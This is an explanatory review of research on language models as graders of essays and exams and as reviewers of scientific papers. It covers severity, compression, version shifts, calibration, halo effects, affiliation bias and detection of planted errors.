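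Telling a model to grade more strictly can correct its leniency too little or too much. When Karjus and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to be stricter on the year 12 essays, it was still lenient by 4.27 points. Habibullah and colleagues had the opposite problem with a "strict" preamble, which told models to award the minimum defensible score and give no partial credit for work that doesn't run. On the vision exam, it raised the average error of 14 of the 17 open models to 8 points or more, and three of them gave almost everyone zero. The commercial models they tried it on did better, but GPT-5.5's error still rose from 2.43 to 4.43. On the machine-learning exam, the same preamble made seven of the 17 open models more accurate, because they had been too generous without it.

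Asking for leniency has a similar drawback. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) told six model configurations to be more generous with partial credit, and all six gave marks closer to the human ones. But the correlation between Gemini 3.1 Pro's totals and the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34, although with 28 students the drop could be due to chance.

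### Weak essays graded up, strong ones graded down

Errors in opposite directions can also offset each other in an average, as with model C. On the Portuguese essays, the models gave the weakest fifth 62 points more than the human graders did, and the strongest fifth 216 points less. This looks like compression, in which a grader keeps its grades too close to the middle of the scale.

A perfect grader could produce much the same pattern. Human grades contain error, and the essays with the lowest human grades include many that were unlucky. When someone grades them again, they tend to do better, and the top essays tend to do worse. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If μ is the average grade and ρ is the share of the variation in human grades that reflects real quality, the grade that an essay deserves is on average

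μ + ρ(*h* − μ)

With μ = 600 and ρ = 0.7, an essay that a person graded 300 deserves 390 on average, and one graded 900 deserves 810. A model that gave every essay the score it deserves would therefore seem, on average, to score the first 90 points too high and the second 90 points too low.

The English essays avoid this problem because they have two human grades. Sunkavalli sorted them by the first rater's grade and compared the models with the second rater, whose errors didn't affect the sorting. Compression still appeared in two of the four sets, where all 11 models became harsher relative to the second rater as the essays improved. A third set showed no clear pattern. In the fourth, which consists of long narratives, the models were relatively more lenient on the better essays. Compression therefore does occur on some exams, but the Portuguese figures probably overstate it.

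Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, report compression in real coursework too. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities, and all three overvalued the weakest work and undervalued the strongest. GPT-5.4 did so even though its prompt included a warning against bunching marks in the middle. Averaging the models' marks didn't reliably help, because the models made the same error.

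Each of these assignments had only one agreed human mark, so the two-rater check isn't possible and some of the pattern may be regression to the mean. The team's method of choosing prompts may also have contributed to the pattern. They tried 27 prompts for each model and kept the one with the smallest squared error. When a model is poor at telling strong work from weak, that measure favors prompts that produce marks near the average.

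### When the provider changes the model

A school that uses only one model may still see its grades shift when the model is updated. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays, and in every pair the average grade differed between versions by more than chance would explain.

| Change of version | Change in average grade |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
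| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The 133-point drop is about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human grades. If a school switched from grading with Sonnet 4.5 to grading with Sonnet 4.6 between two year groups of equal ability, the second group would seem to write much worse.

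Sunkavalli had predicted that such shifts would leave agreement with human grades unchanged, but agreement clearly changed in four of the five cases. A drop in agreement can therefore serve as a warning, but a school can't tell from it whether grades have gone up or down, or by how much.

All the models ran on one commercial platform, so changes in how the platform ran them may explain part of the shifts. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, ruled this out by using fixed copies of open models to score machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations, so newer models aren't always harsher. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different rationale for each.

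*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with the newer Opus 5.5 on a small set of research papers. Opus 5.5 accepted far fewer of them under every prompt tried, so the prompt doesn't seem to cause the difference in severity either.

To detect a shift, a school can have both versions grade the same *m* essays and look at the differences. If *D* is the average difference and *s* the standard deviation of the differences, then

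*t* = *D* / (*s* / √*m*)

and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance. In the audit, *s* lay between 47 and 104 points. With 20 essays, a shift of 133 points gives a *t* of at least 5.7, while a shift of 19 points gives at most 1.8. Sunkavalli's simulations agree with this. A 20-essay check caught each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, and the smallest needed about 100 essays.

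This check needs only the old version's grades for the same essays, not human grades. A school should save those grades in advance, because the old version may become unavailable, as Sonnet 4 did. Adding human grades provides a fixed standard. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses a fixed set of human-graded items to separate a change in the grader from a change in the incoming work, since only the grader can change the scores of old items. The school should also check the spread and order of the new grades, because an average would not show that a model like Mistral Small 3.2 had stopped distinguishing between texts.

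### Calibrating on human-graded essays

Calibration means correcting a model's grades using a sample that people have graded. The simplest method is to estimate the model's severity from that sample and adjust every later grade by that amount.

Sunkavalli tested this on Portuguese essays outside the sample. Without calibration, the root-mean-square error averaged 191 points across the models. It fell to 167 with 10 human-graded essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100, so most of the benefit came from the first 10. Adjusting the spread of the grades as well reduced it to 154. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution did worse, at 178, because it fitted chance features of the sample.

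The effect on students is clearest at a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays and wrongly passed 1%. Calibration on 100 essays cut wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes to 16%, so total mistakes fell from 57% to 26%. The model had become less strict, but no better at telling a pass from a fail. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the 12 models should decide passes and fails alone.

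The unreliable Portuguese grades make those percentages uncertain. One of the English sets has more reliable grades, and the uncalibrated models did badly there too. If we treat the second rater's verdicts as correct, the typical model wrongly failed 66% of all essays, while the first rater wrongly failed 4%.

Calibration can change which model is the better choice. On the Portuguese essays, Sonnet 4.6, the harshest of the 12 graders, had a typical error of 243 points, compared with 183 for Llama 3.3, the only lenient one. Mean squared error is the square of the average bias plus the variance of the remaining error, so removing Sonnet's 189-point bias leaves √(243² − 189²), or about 153. The same calculation for Llama 3.3 gives about 180, so Sonnet would be more accurate after calibration.

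Grading each essay several times and averaging the results makes the grade steadier, but doesn't correct a grader that is too harsh or too lenient. Most models in the audit were already consistent after a single run, though others have been less so. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 67 Italian university essays and found weak consistency across three repeats, as well as low agreement with the human grades.

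A single correction also can't repair compression, because weak and strong essays need opposite adjustments. Further training on human grades can do more. Habibullah and colleagues trained five small open models on about 3,900 graded answers from their two exams. For students whose work was not in the training data, the average error on the vision exam fell from 5.54 to 1.87 points out of 35, and the bias shrank to less than one point. After training, the "strict" preamble had almost no effect. Few teachers have thousands of graded answers, though, and a hundred is more realistic for a single course.

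### Sub-scores that influence one another

Many rubrics include several scores, such as one for argument and one for grammar. If a model gives them all in one reply, the first scores can anchor the later ones, just as scores from a previous round of review can.

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 rate news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in a single reply. Its scores for coherence and consistency (whether the summary matches the article's facts) correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. GPT-3.5's coherence scores matched the experts' less well when it rated coherence third or fourth rather than first.

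Some correlation between sub-scores is legitimate, because good writers tend to be good at several things. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to control for each essay's overall quality and each grader's severity, and measured the correlation that remained. Researchers who study human graders call this carry-over from one sub-score to another the halo effect.

Whether models show more of it than people is unresolved. The planned comparison used the models' scores on the Portuguese essays and human scores on the English ones, and the models did worse (0.26 against 0.15). Sunkavalli then had the models score the same English essays as the people, and the result reversed. The median model's figure was 0.19 on one set and 0.37 on the other, while the human raters' figures ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. The measure is unstable, since the same human raters' figures were no higher than 0.26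 in an analysis without the models. Sunkavalli also notes that the second comparison might never have happened if the first had favoured the models.

The evidence for the remedy, scoring each skill in a separate call, is stronger. When six of the cheaper models did this on 125 Portuguese essays, the median carry-over fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. But separate calls also give each sub-score its own random error, which weakens the correlation between sub-scores without making any of them more accurate. A teacher who wants to tell students which skill to work on would still need to compare the sub-scores with human ones. Separate scoring doesn't correct severity either. Karjus and colleagues used a separate call for each of nine criteria, and GPT-4.1 was still lenient.

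Carry-over may also affect a grader that updates its verdict as it goes. In a chat-based exam described in *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), GPT-5.2 revised a student's grade after every turn and seems to have awarded the top grade too readily. The same model was stricter when it read the finished transcript afresh, probably because in its running grades it had given students too much credit for answers drawn out by the examiner's detailed follow-up questions. Only 40 exams were available for comparison, and the two authors, who each regraded ten without seeing the model's grades, differed in strictness.

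## Language models as reviewers of scientific papers

Reviewing a scientific paper combines two tasks from the earlier sections: rating a text, as an essay grader does, and looking for faults, as a code reviewer does. The paper's authors are also arguing for their own work. Most of the research uses papers and reviews from machine-learning conferences, because several of them publish both on the website OpenReview.

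### What conferences allow

Conferences differ on whether reviewers may use language models. For 2026, ICML, a large machine-learning conference, requires authors and reviewers to declare either a conservative or a permissive approach to language models and pairs them on that basis (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026, *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*). AAAI, another AI conference, has launched what it calls an AI-powered peer review assessment system, which *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) cites as a sign of growing enthusiasm.

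Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) note in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* that CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction, cautions against using models in peer review. ACM, the society behind CHI, warns in its policy that generated text can be "plausible-sounding garbage". Pasting an unpublished manuscript into a chatbot can also breach confidentiality.

ICLR tried a more limited use in 2025, when a model offered optional feedback on about 20,000 human-written reviews and people still set the ratings. Zhu and colleagues report that 27% of the reviewers updated their reviews, which became 80 words longer and more informative.

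Reviewers also use models outside any official scheme. Sharma, Joachims and Dean estimated how common this is by counting words that models use more often than people do. In the latest ICLR they studied, 26.65% of reviews appeared to contain more than 15% model-written text, compared with 3.31% of papers. This method doesn't show whether a reviewer used a model to choose the rating or only to tidy the wording.

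### Ratings above the human ones

In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) asked nine open-weight models to rate papers from 1 to 10. They compared these ratings with those human reviewers had given the same papers, mostly at ICLR and NeurIPS between 2017 and 2023. In their summary, they report that the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.15 with the human ratings and were 3 to 5 points too high.

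Neither figure fairly describes how the models reviewed full papers. The published correlations come from five models that saw only the title, keywords and abstract. These models rated the idea, while humans rated the whole paper, so a weak correlation is unsurprising.

The overestimate of 3 to 5 points comes from comparing the models' average ratings, which ranged from 7.5 to 9.0, with human medians of 3 to 7. But an average overestimate can't be larger than the average absolute error, which was between 2.1 points (gpt-oss-120b) and 3.4 points (Llama 3.3 70B) when the models were given full papers. An overestimate of more than 3.4 points is therefore possible only for the weak papers. The error was 4.5 to 6.2 points for papers that people rated 3 or lower, but only about 0.6 to 1.0 for papers they rated 7 or higher.

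The scale probably caused part of the inflation, because the prompt asked for a number from 1 to 10 without saying what the numbers meant. At ICLR a 6 is a borderline acceptance, so an 8 is higher praise than it may sound. Akella and colleagues later told two of the models that most papers should score between 4 and 7 and only 5% should get an 8 or more, and also let them reason for longer. The average error fell from 1.88 to 1.13 for gpt-oss-120b and from 2.78 to 1.85 for Qwen3-Next-80B. That doesn't show that the models became better at judging papers, because knowing where most ratings fall would reduce the error even for a model that hadn't read the papers.

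Zhu and colleagues handled the scale differently, giving GPT-5-mini an example paper for each possible rating that all of the paper's human reviewers had given it. On 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, the model's ratings averaged 6.86 and the human ratings 5.70. At ICLR, the model overrated papers with a human average of 3.5 by 2.48 points and underrated those with an average of 7.5 by 0.34. This resembles the compression seen in essay grading, and here too sorting papers by their human ratings exaggerates the pattern somewhat.

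In the study, 479 of 500 rejected ICLR papers (95.8%) would have been acceptable on the model's ratings. That figure depends on a low threshold of 5.0. At least 95% of the papers accepted as posters had human ratings of 5.0 or higher. ICLR 2023 allowed only the ratings 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so a paper had to get a 3 or a 1 to fall below the threshold. But the model rated only 18% of all the ICLR papers below 6. Even if all of those were rejected papers, more than 60% of the rejected papers would still have passed at a stricter threshold of 6.

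The table shows how the model's ratings of the ICLR papers changed with the prompt.

| Rating | No example papers | Example papers | Told to be the most critical reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| 5 | 2% | 15% | 13% |
| 6 | 31% | 32% | 73% |
| 8 | 66% | 50% | 7% |

The example papers made the model more likely to give a rating below 6. The instruction to be critical cut the share of 8s from 50% to 7%, but most of those papers moved to a 6, which is still on the accepting side. The share of papers rated 6 or higher was 82% with the example papers and 80% with the critical instruction, so the model gave lower ratings without becoming much more likely to reject papers.

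A model can also be too harsh, depending on which part of the process it takes over. Sharma, Joachims and Dean had GPT-4o write its own reviews of ICLR 2025 papers, and nearly all its ratings were 6 or 7, whatever the quality of the paper. They then gave GPT-4o the human reviews of 230 papers and asked it to make the final decisions, as a senior reviewer called an area chair normally does. It accepted 44 papers, while the area chairs had accepted 107. All 44 were among the 107, so GPT-4o rejected 59% of the papers that the conference accepted. The team suggests that it may have lacked reviewers' shared understanding of the scores, for example that an 8, officially just an "accept", usually means a very good paper.

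Comparisons between conferences also need to account for differences in rating scales. On accepted papers with little sign of model-written text, GPT-4o's ratings were higher than human ratings by 0.71 points at ICLR and 0.76 points at ICML. ICLR's scale runs from 1 to 10 and ICML's from 1 to 5, so the gap is 8% of the range at ICLR and 19% at ICML.

### How much human reviewers agree

All these comparisons treat human ratings as the reference, but human reviewers often disagree. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS in which two committees assessed the same papers, and each would have rejected about 57% of the papers the other accepted. A committee that accepted a quarter of the papers at random would have rejected 75% of the other's choices, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. Akella and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers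 typically differed by 1.0 to 1.5 points on a 10-point scale. A model that differs from one reviewer by a point therefore agrees with that reviewer about as closely as another person would.

Disagreement among people also limits how well any model can correlate with them. If *q* is a paper's real quality, *m* the model's rating, *h* the human rating and ρ the share of the variation in human ratings that reflects quality, then, provided the human errors are independent of the model's ratings,

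corr(*m*, *h*) = corr(*m*, *q*) · √ρ

With ρ = 0.5, even a model that judged quality perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.71 with the human ratings. Correcting for the noise in those ratings, an observed correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a correlation of 0.21 with real quality, which is still low.

The difference in average ratings needs a separate explanation, because random disagreements largely cancel out over a thousand papers. The 1.16-point gap could be an error or a different convention about what a 6 means. A single correction could remove a constant gap, but not the compression, which is the more serious problem.

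Sharma, Joachims and Dean have the best evidence on whether a language model's ratings track paper quality, because they ran the same test on human reviewers. They set aside one random human review of each paper, used its rating as a rough measure of quality, and compared the other human ratings and GPT-4o's ratings with it. The other human ratings rose clearly with the rating set aside, while GPT-4o's stayed almost flat. A single review is a noisy measure, but both comparisons use the same one, so disagreement among human reviewers can't explain the difference.

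Model ratings can also be compared with citations instead of human opinion. Akella and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b's ratings correlated better with citations after five years (0.21) than human ratings did (0.14). However, citations reflect popularity as well as quality, and papers old enough to have five years of citations may already have been well known when the model was trained, whereas the human reviewers had to judge them before anyone had cited them.

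These results come from models older or smaller than the best current ones. A model's severity can change from one version to the next, as it did among the essay graders, so a conference can't assume that a new model will be lenient just because GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini were.

### Weaknesses that the authors had already listed

Some conferences, including NeurIPS, encourage authors to state the limitations of their work. In *Are We There Yet?*, Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured how much the points in reviews of 500 such papers overlapped with the limitations the authors had stated. The overlap was 4.5 times as high for GPT-4o's reviews as for human ones. Three open models from the same year also repeated the authors' points more than human reviewers did.

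In one example, a paper on training chatbots stated that its experiments relied on a single main benchmark and mostly fixed settings, that the method hadn't been validated on larger models, and that the reasons it worked weren't fully understood. GPT-4o's review listed all four limitations as weaknesses.

The simplest explanation is that the prompt asked for reasons to reject the paper and the model copied them from the limitations section, where they were already listed. The model might still have examined the rest of the paper properly, in which case the review is just less informative than it looks.

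Confirmation bias would do more harm. If the model accepts the authors' account of the paper's faults, it may assume the rest is sound and miss faults they left out. Ye, Pang and colleagues point out that authors could exploit this by admitting only minor problems they can easily fix before replying to the reviewers.

Comparing the model with human reviewers can't show which explanation is right. Human reviewers may notice the same limitations but leave them out because the paper already states them, or because they don't want to punish honesty. So low overlap doesn't prove independent thinking, and the model may have missed nothing even when overlap is high.

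A clearer test would be to have a model review the same paper with and without its limitations section. If the model finds the same weaknesses both times, it didn't need the section. If it finds fewer weaknesses and no new ones without the section, it was probably copying. If it finds serious faults that it missed when the section was present, the section was limiting its search. The experimenter could also insert a false limitation, such as "we tested on only one dataset" in a paper that used five. A model that repeats this claim hasn't checked it against the rest of the paper.

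In a different test, Ye, Pang and colleagues gave three reviewing systems only the title, abstract and introduction, where authors describe what they have achieved but present little of the evidence. The average ratings were almost the same as for the whole paper (5.11 and 5.34 for one system, 3.36 and 3.41 for another, and 5.76 and 5.82 for the third). The systems may have relied on the authors' claims. But a system that gives nearly every paper a similar rating would produce the same averages, and GPT-4o's reviews in the later study were similarly clustered. The test would be more informative if it used papers with impressive introductions and weak results.

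### The author's name and university

Reviewers at ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML don't see who wrote a paper, but reviewers at many journals do. A model can respond differently to the same text when the supposed author changes, as the earlier section on attribution showed. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested whether this happens when models review papers, using 252 ICLR 2025 submissions, half accepted and half rejected. Nine models rated each paper from 1 to 10 under invented authors from eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked universities.

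The researchers recorded both the whole-number rating the model gave and an expected rating, the average of all possible ratings weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. The expected rating can reveal a preference too small to change the whole number. The table shows results for accepted papers. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons in which the model gave the higher rating to the paper from the highly ranked university, followed by the percentage in which it gave the higher rating to the paper from the lower-ranked one. The rest were ties.

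| Model | Whole-number rating | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2 / 7.4 | – |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7 / 9.8 | 49.8 / 29.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3 / 6.2 | – |
| Ministral 8B | 4.3 / 1.5 | 68.6 / 26.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 / 1.1 | 56.8 / 27.7 |

Every model favoured the highly ranked universities, but most whole-number ratings were ties. The expected ratings show a more consistent preference, which Macharla Vasu and colleagues call a hidden bias. These percentages show how often a rating was higher, not how much higher. The researchers rounded the expected ratings to two decimal places, so a difference of 0.01 would count as a win. The hidden preference would affect an author only if a conference used the expected ratings or the paper were on the edge between two whole numbers.

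Some of the published figures make the effect on decisions look larger than it was. QwQ 32B accepted 21.4% of the papers that had been rejected when the author was at a highly ranked university and 17.5% when the author was at a lower-ranked one, so the university's rank accounts for about 4 percentage points. For papers that had been accepted, a lower-ranked university raised the share that the model rejected from 3.2% to 7.9%. Ye, Pang and colleagues found an effect of similar size in 2024, when replacing the authors' affiliations or names with famous ones raised the share of positive ratings from 36.8% to about 41%.

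Gender had a weaker and less consistent effect. GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small rated papers higher slightly more often under women's names, while Gemini tended to favour men's. Seniority and publication record mattered more. In 20% to 50% of comparisons, depending on the model, a paper got a higher rating when its author had 100 publications at leading venues than when the author had none, and the reverse was rare.

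A paper's text is much better evidence of its quality than an author's publication record, though record and quality may well be correlated in real submissions. Giving weight to the record also rewards earlier successes a second time, which puts new researchers at a disadvantage. Removing names and affiliations from the text before a model sees it is a simple remedy, and double-blind conferences already require it.

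### Papers written by a model

A model may also favour a paper because of how it is written. *LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 human-written ICLR submissions with 100 papers that DeepSeek models had written on the same topics. A reviewing system based on DeepSeek-R1 simulated the review process from first reviews through rebuttals to a decision, and accepted papers with an average score of at least 6.

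The model-written papers scored 6.21 on average and the human-written ones 5.94. Many scores were close to 6, so this small difference led the system to accept 78% of the model-written papers but 49% of the human-written ones. The preference also appeared when GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 did the reviewing.

The model-written papers can't have been better science, because the models predicted the results instead of running experiments. A reviewer who sees only the text can't necessarily detect this, so the finding shows the risk of judging a paper without its data or code more than it shows a failure to spot obvious nonsense.

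People judged 15 pairs of papers on the same topic and preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of judgments and the model-written one in 33.3%. However, Li, Gu and colleagues chose the pairs where the system's scores differed most, so people probably disagree with it less often on ordinary pairs.

A better test of style was to have a model rewrite parts of human-written papers while preserving their content. After the model polished 40% of the text, one group's average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This increase is nearly as large as the gap in scores between human-written and model-written papers, so wording alone could account for much of that gap. But some of the polishing may have made the papers clearer, which would justify a slightly higher score.

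In the simulation, a model also revised low-scoring papers using their reviews. The average score rose from 5.66 to 6.02 for human-written papers and from 5.79 to 6.09 for model-written ones. People checked 174 criticisms that rewriting could address in the model-written papers and found improvements on 81 of them (47%). The revisions therefore did some good, but the higher scores don't reliably measure how much. Part of the rise may be regression to the mean, which the simulation could have measured by re-reviewing unchanged copies. The revised papers also contained more of the model's own writing, which raised scores by itself in the polishing test.

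After five rounds of revision, the system still rejected 5% of the human-written papers. Many low-scoring papers dealt with subjects such as bias, risk and attacks on AI systems, and among human-written papers, those with more negative words in the abstract got lower scores. Li, Gu and colleagues conclude that models undervalue critical research. This is plausible, since a model could mistake the problems a paper describes for flaws in the paper itself. But the papers that never passed may also have been weaker, since ICLR's reviewers gave them only about 5 out of 10 and the researchers mention just one that a conference accepted. To separate the effect of subject from that of quality, researchers could give the model the same findings in neutral and in negative wording.

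### Favouritism or leniency towards weak papers

If models prefer model-written text, reviewers who use models might give higher ratings to papers written with a model's help. Sharma, Joachims and Dean looked for this in more than 125,000 real pairs of papers and reviews, using their vocabulary method to identify model-assisted texts. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, model-assisted reviews rated human-written papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and model-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The 0.38-point difference looks like favouritism towards model-assisted papers.

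Most of that difference disappeared in comparisons between reviews of the same paper. Among the 10,945 papers with at least one review of each kind, scores in model-assisted reviews were 0.24 points higher for human-written papers and 0.34 points higher for model-assisted ones. The remaining difference of 0.10 points could be due to chance (p = 0.058).

The likely reason is that model-assisted reviewers are more lenient towards weak papers, whoever wrote them. When a held-out human review gave a paper 3 or lower, model-assisted reviews scored it about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the other human reviews did. The gap nearly disappeared for better papers. Model-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the lowest-rated group and 2.2% of the highest, so they benefited more from the leniency.

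GPT-4o's own reviews show how a reviewer that treats all papers alike can appear to favour model-assisted ones. Suppose it rates every paper 6.5, while people give human-written papers an average of 5 and model-assisted papers an average of 4. Its ratings would exceed the human ones by 1.5 points for the first group and 2.5 for the second, even though it treated both identically. In the real data, the gaps were 1.62 points for human-written papers and 2.25 for model-assisted papers. The difference between these gaps disappeared among accepted papers.

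This doesn't rule out some favouritism. One of the team's analyses found about half a point of extra leniency towards model-assisted papers of middling quality. The comparison within papers didn't confirm it, but there were only 65 or 66 model-assisted papers in each of the two middle groups, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The study also doesn't contradict *LLM-REVAL*, where a model wrote every word of the papers and no person could correct the reviewer's ratings. Real reviewers who use a model may overrule it or decide on the rating before asking it to write anything.

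It is also unclear whether the leniency comes from the model or the reviewer. Reviewers who use a model may have less time or expertise, and they might have been more generous to weak papers anyway. Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers. Isolating the model's effect would require an experiment that randomly assigns reviewers to work with or without one.

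### Errors planted in papers

Planted errors, like those in Song's experiment, give researchers a reference that doesn't depend on reviewers' opinions. In one example from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a "2.25× speed-up" becomes "2.5×" in one place but not in the results. In another, the altered paper says that its authors trained and tested on the same data, although a later section describes separate sets. As *Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out, a model can't find such errors directly by searching online, because they exist only in the altered copy.

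Models miss most of the planted errors in two of these tests. *FLAWS* (2025) contains 713 pairs of papers and errors, and each error undermines one of its paper's main claims. GPT-5 did best, identifying 39.1% of the errors when allowed to name ten suspicious passages per paper. If it named all ten each time, about 4% of those passages would be the planted error. The others might be genuine faults already in the paper or false alarms, and the detection rate doesn't distinguish between them.

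*ProReviewer* (2026) tested reviewing systems on 115 papers with one error each and counted an error as found only if the review listed it among the weaknesses. Three systems based on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, found 15% to 21% of the errors. They did worst on errors in a paper's findings, catching about one in ten. A specialised system built on a much smaller model found 27%. Some of the errors it was counted as missing appeared in its working log but not in its final review.

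The results depend heavily on which errors the researchers choose. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models quickly found the first set because the errors were so basic, and making harder ones meant deleting text as well as altering it. A paper that no longer explains how the researchers assigned people to groups is faulty, but a reviewer has to notice that the explanation is missing. A detection rate of 39% on one set and 90% on another may therefore reflect differences between the errors more than differences between the reviewers.

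Different models also tended to catch different errors in that study, so combining several reviews should find more of them, but it would also combine the models' false alarms. To measure those false alarms, researchers need to have the same models review the unaltered papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, where they tested twelve reviewing systems on 30 astrophysics and machine-learning papers, both with and without a total of 357 planted errors.

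One of the twelve was their own system, which looks up cited papers, checks mathematics with algebra software and runs code to test numerical claims. It led in catching citation errors, except on the machine-learning papers, where its result was not significantly different from that of the best single model. Even without looking up sources, the models seem to be more reliable on that literature, so lookups are likely to help most in fields where a model is less reliable.
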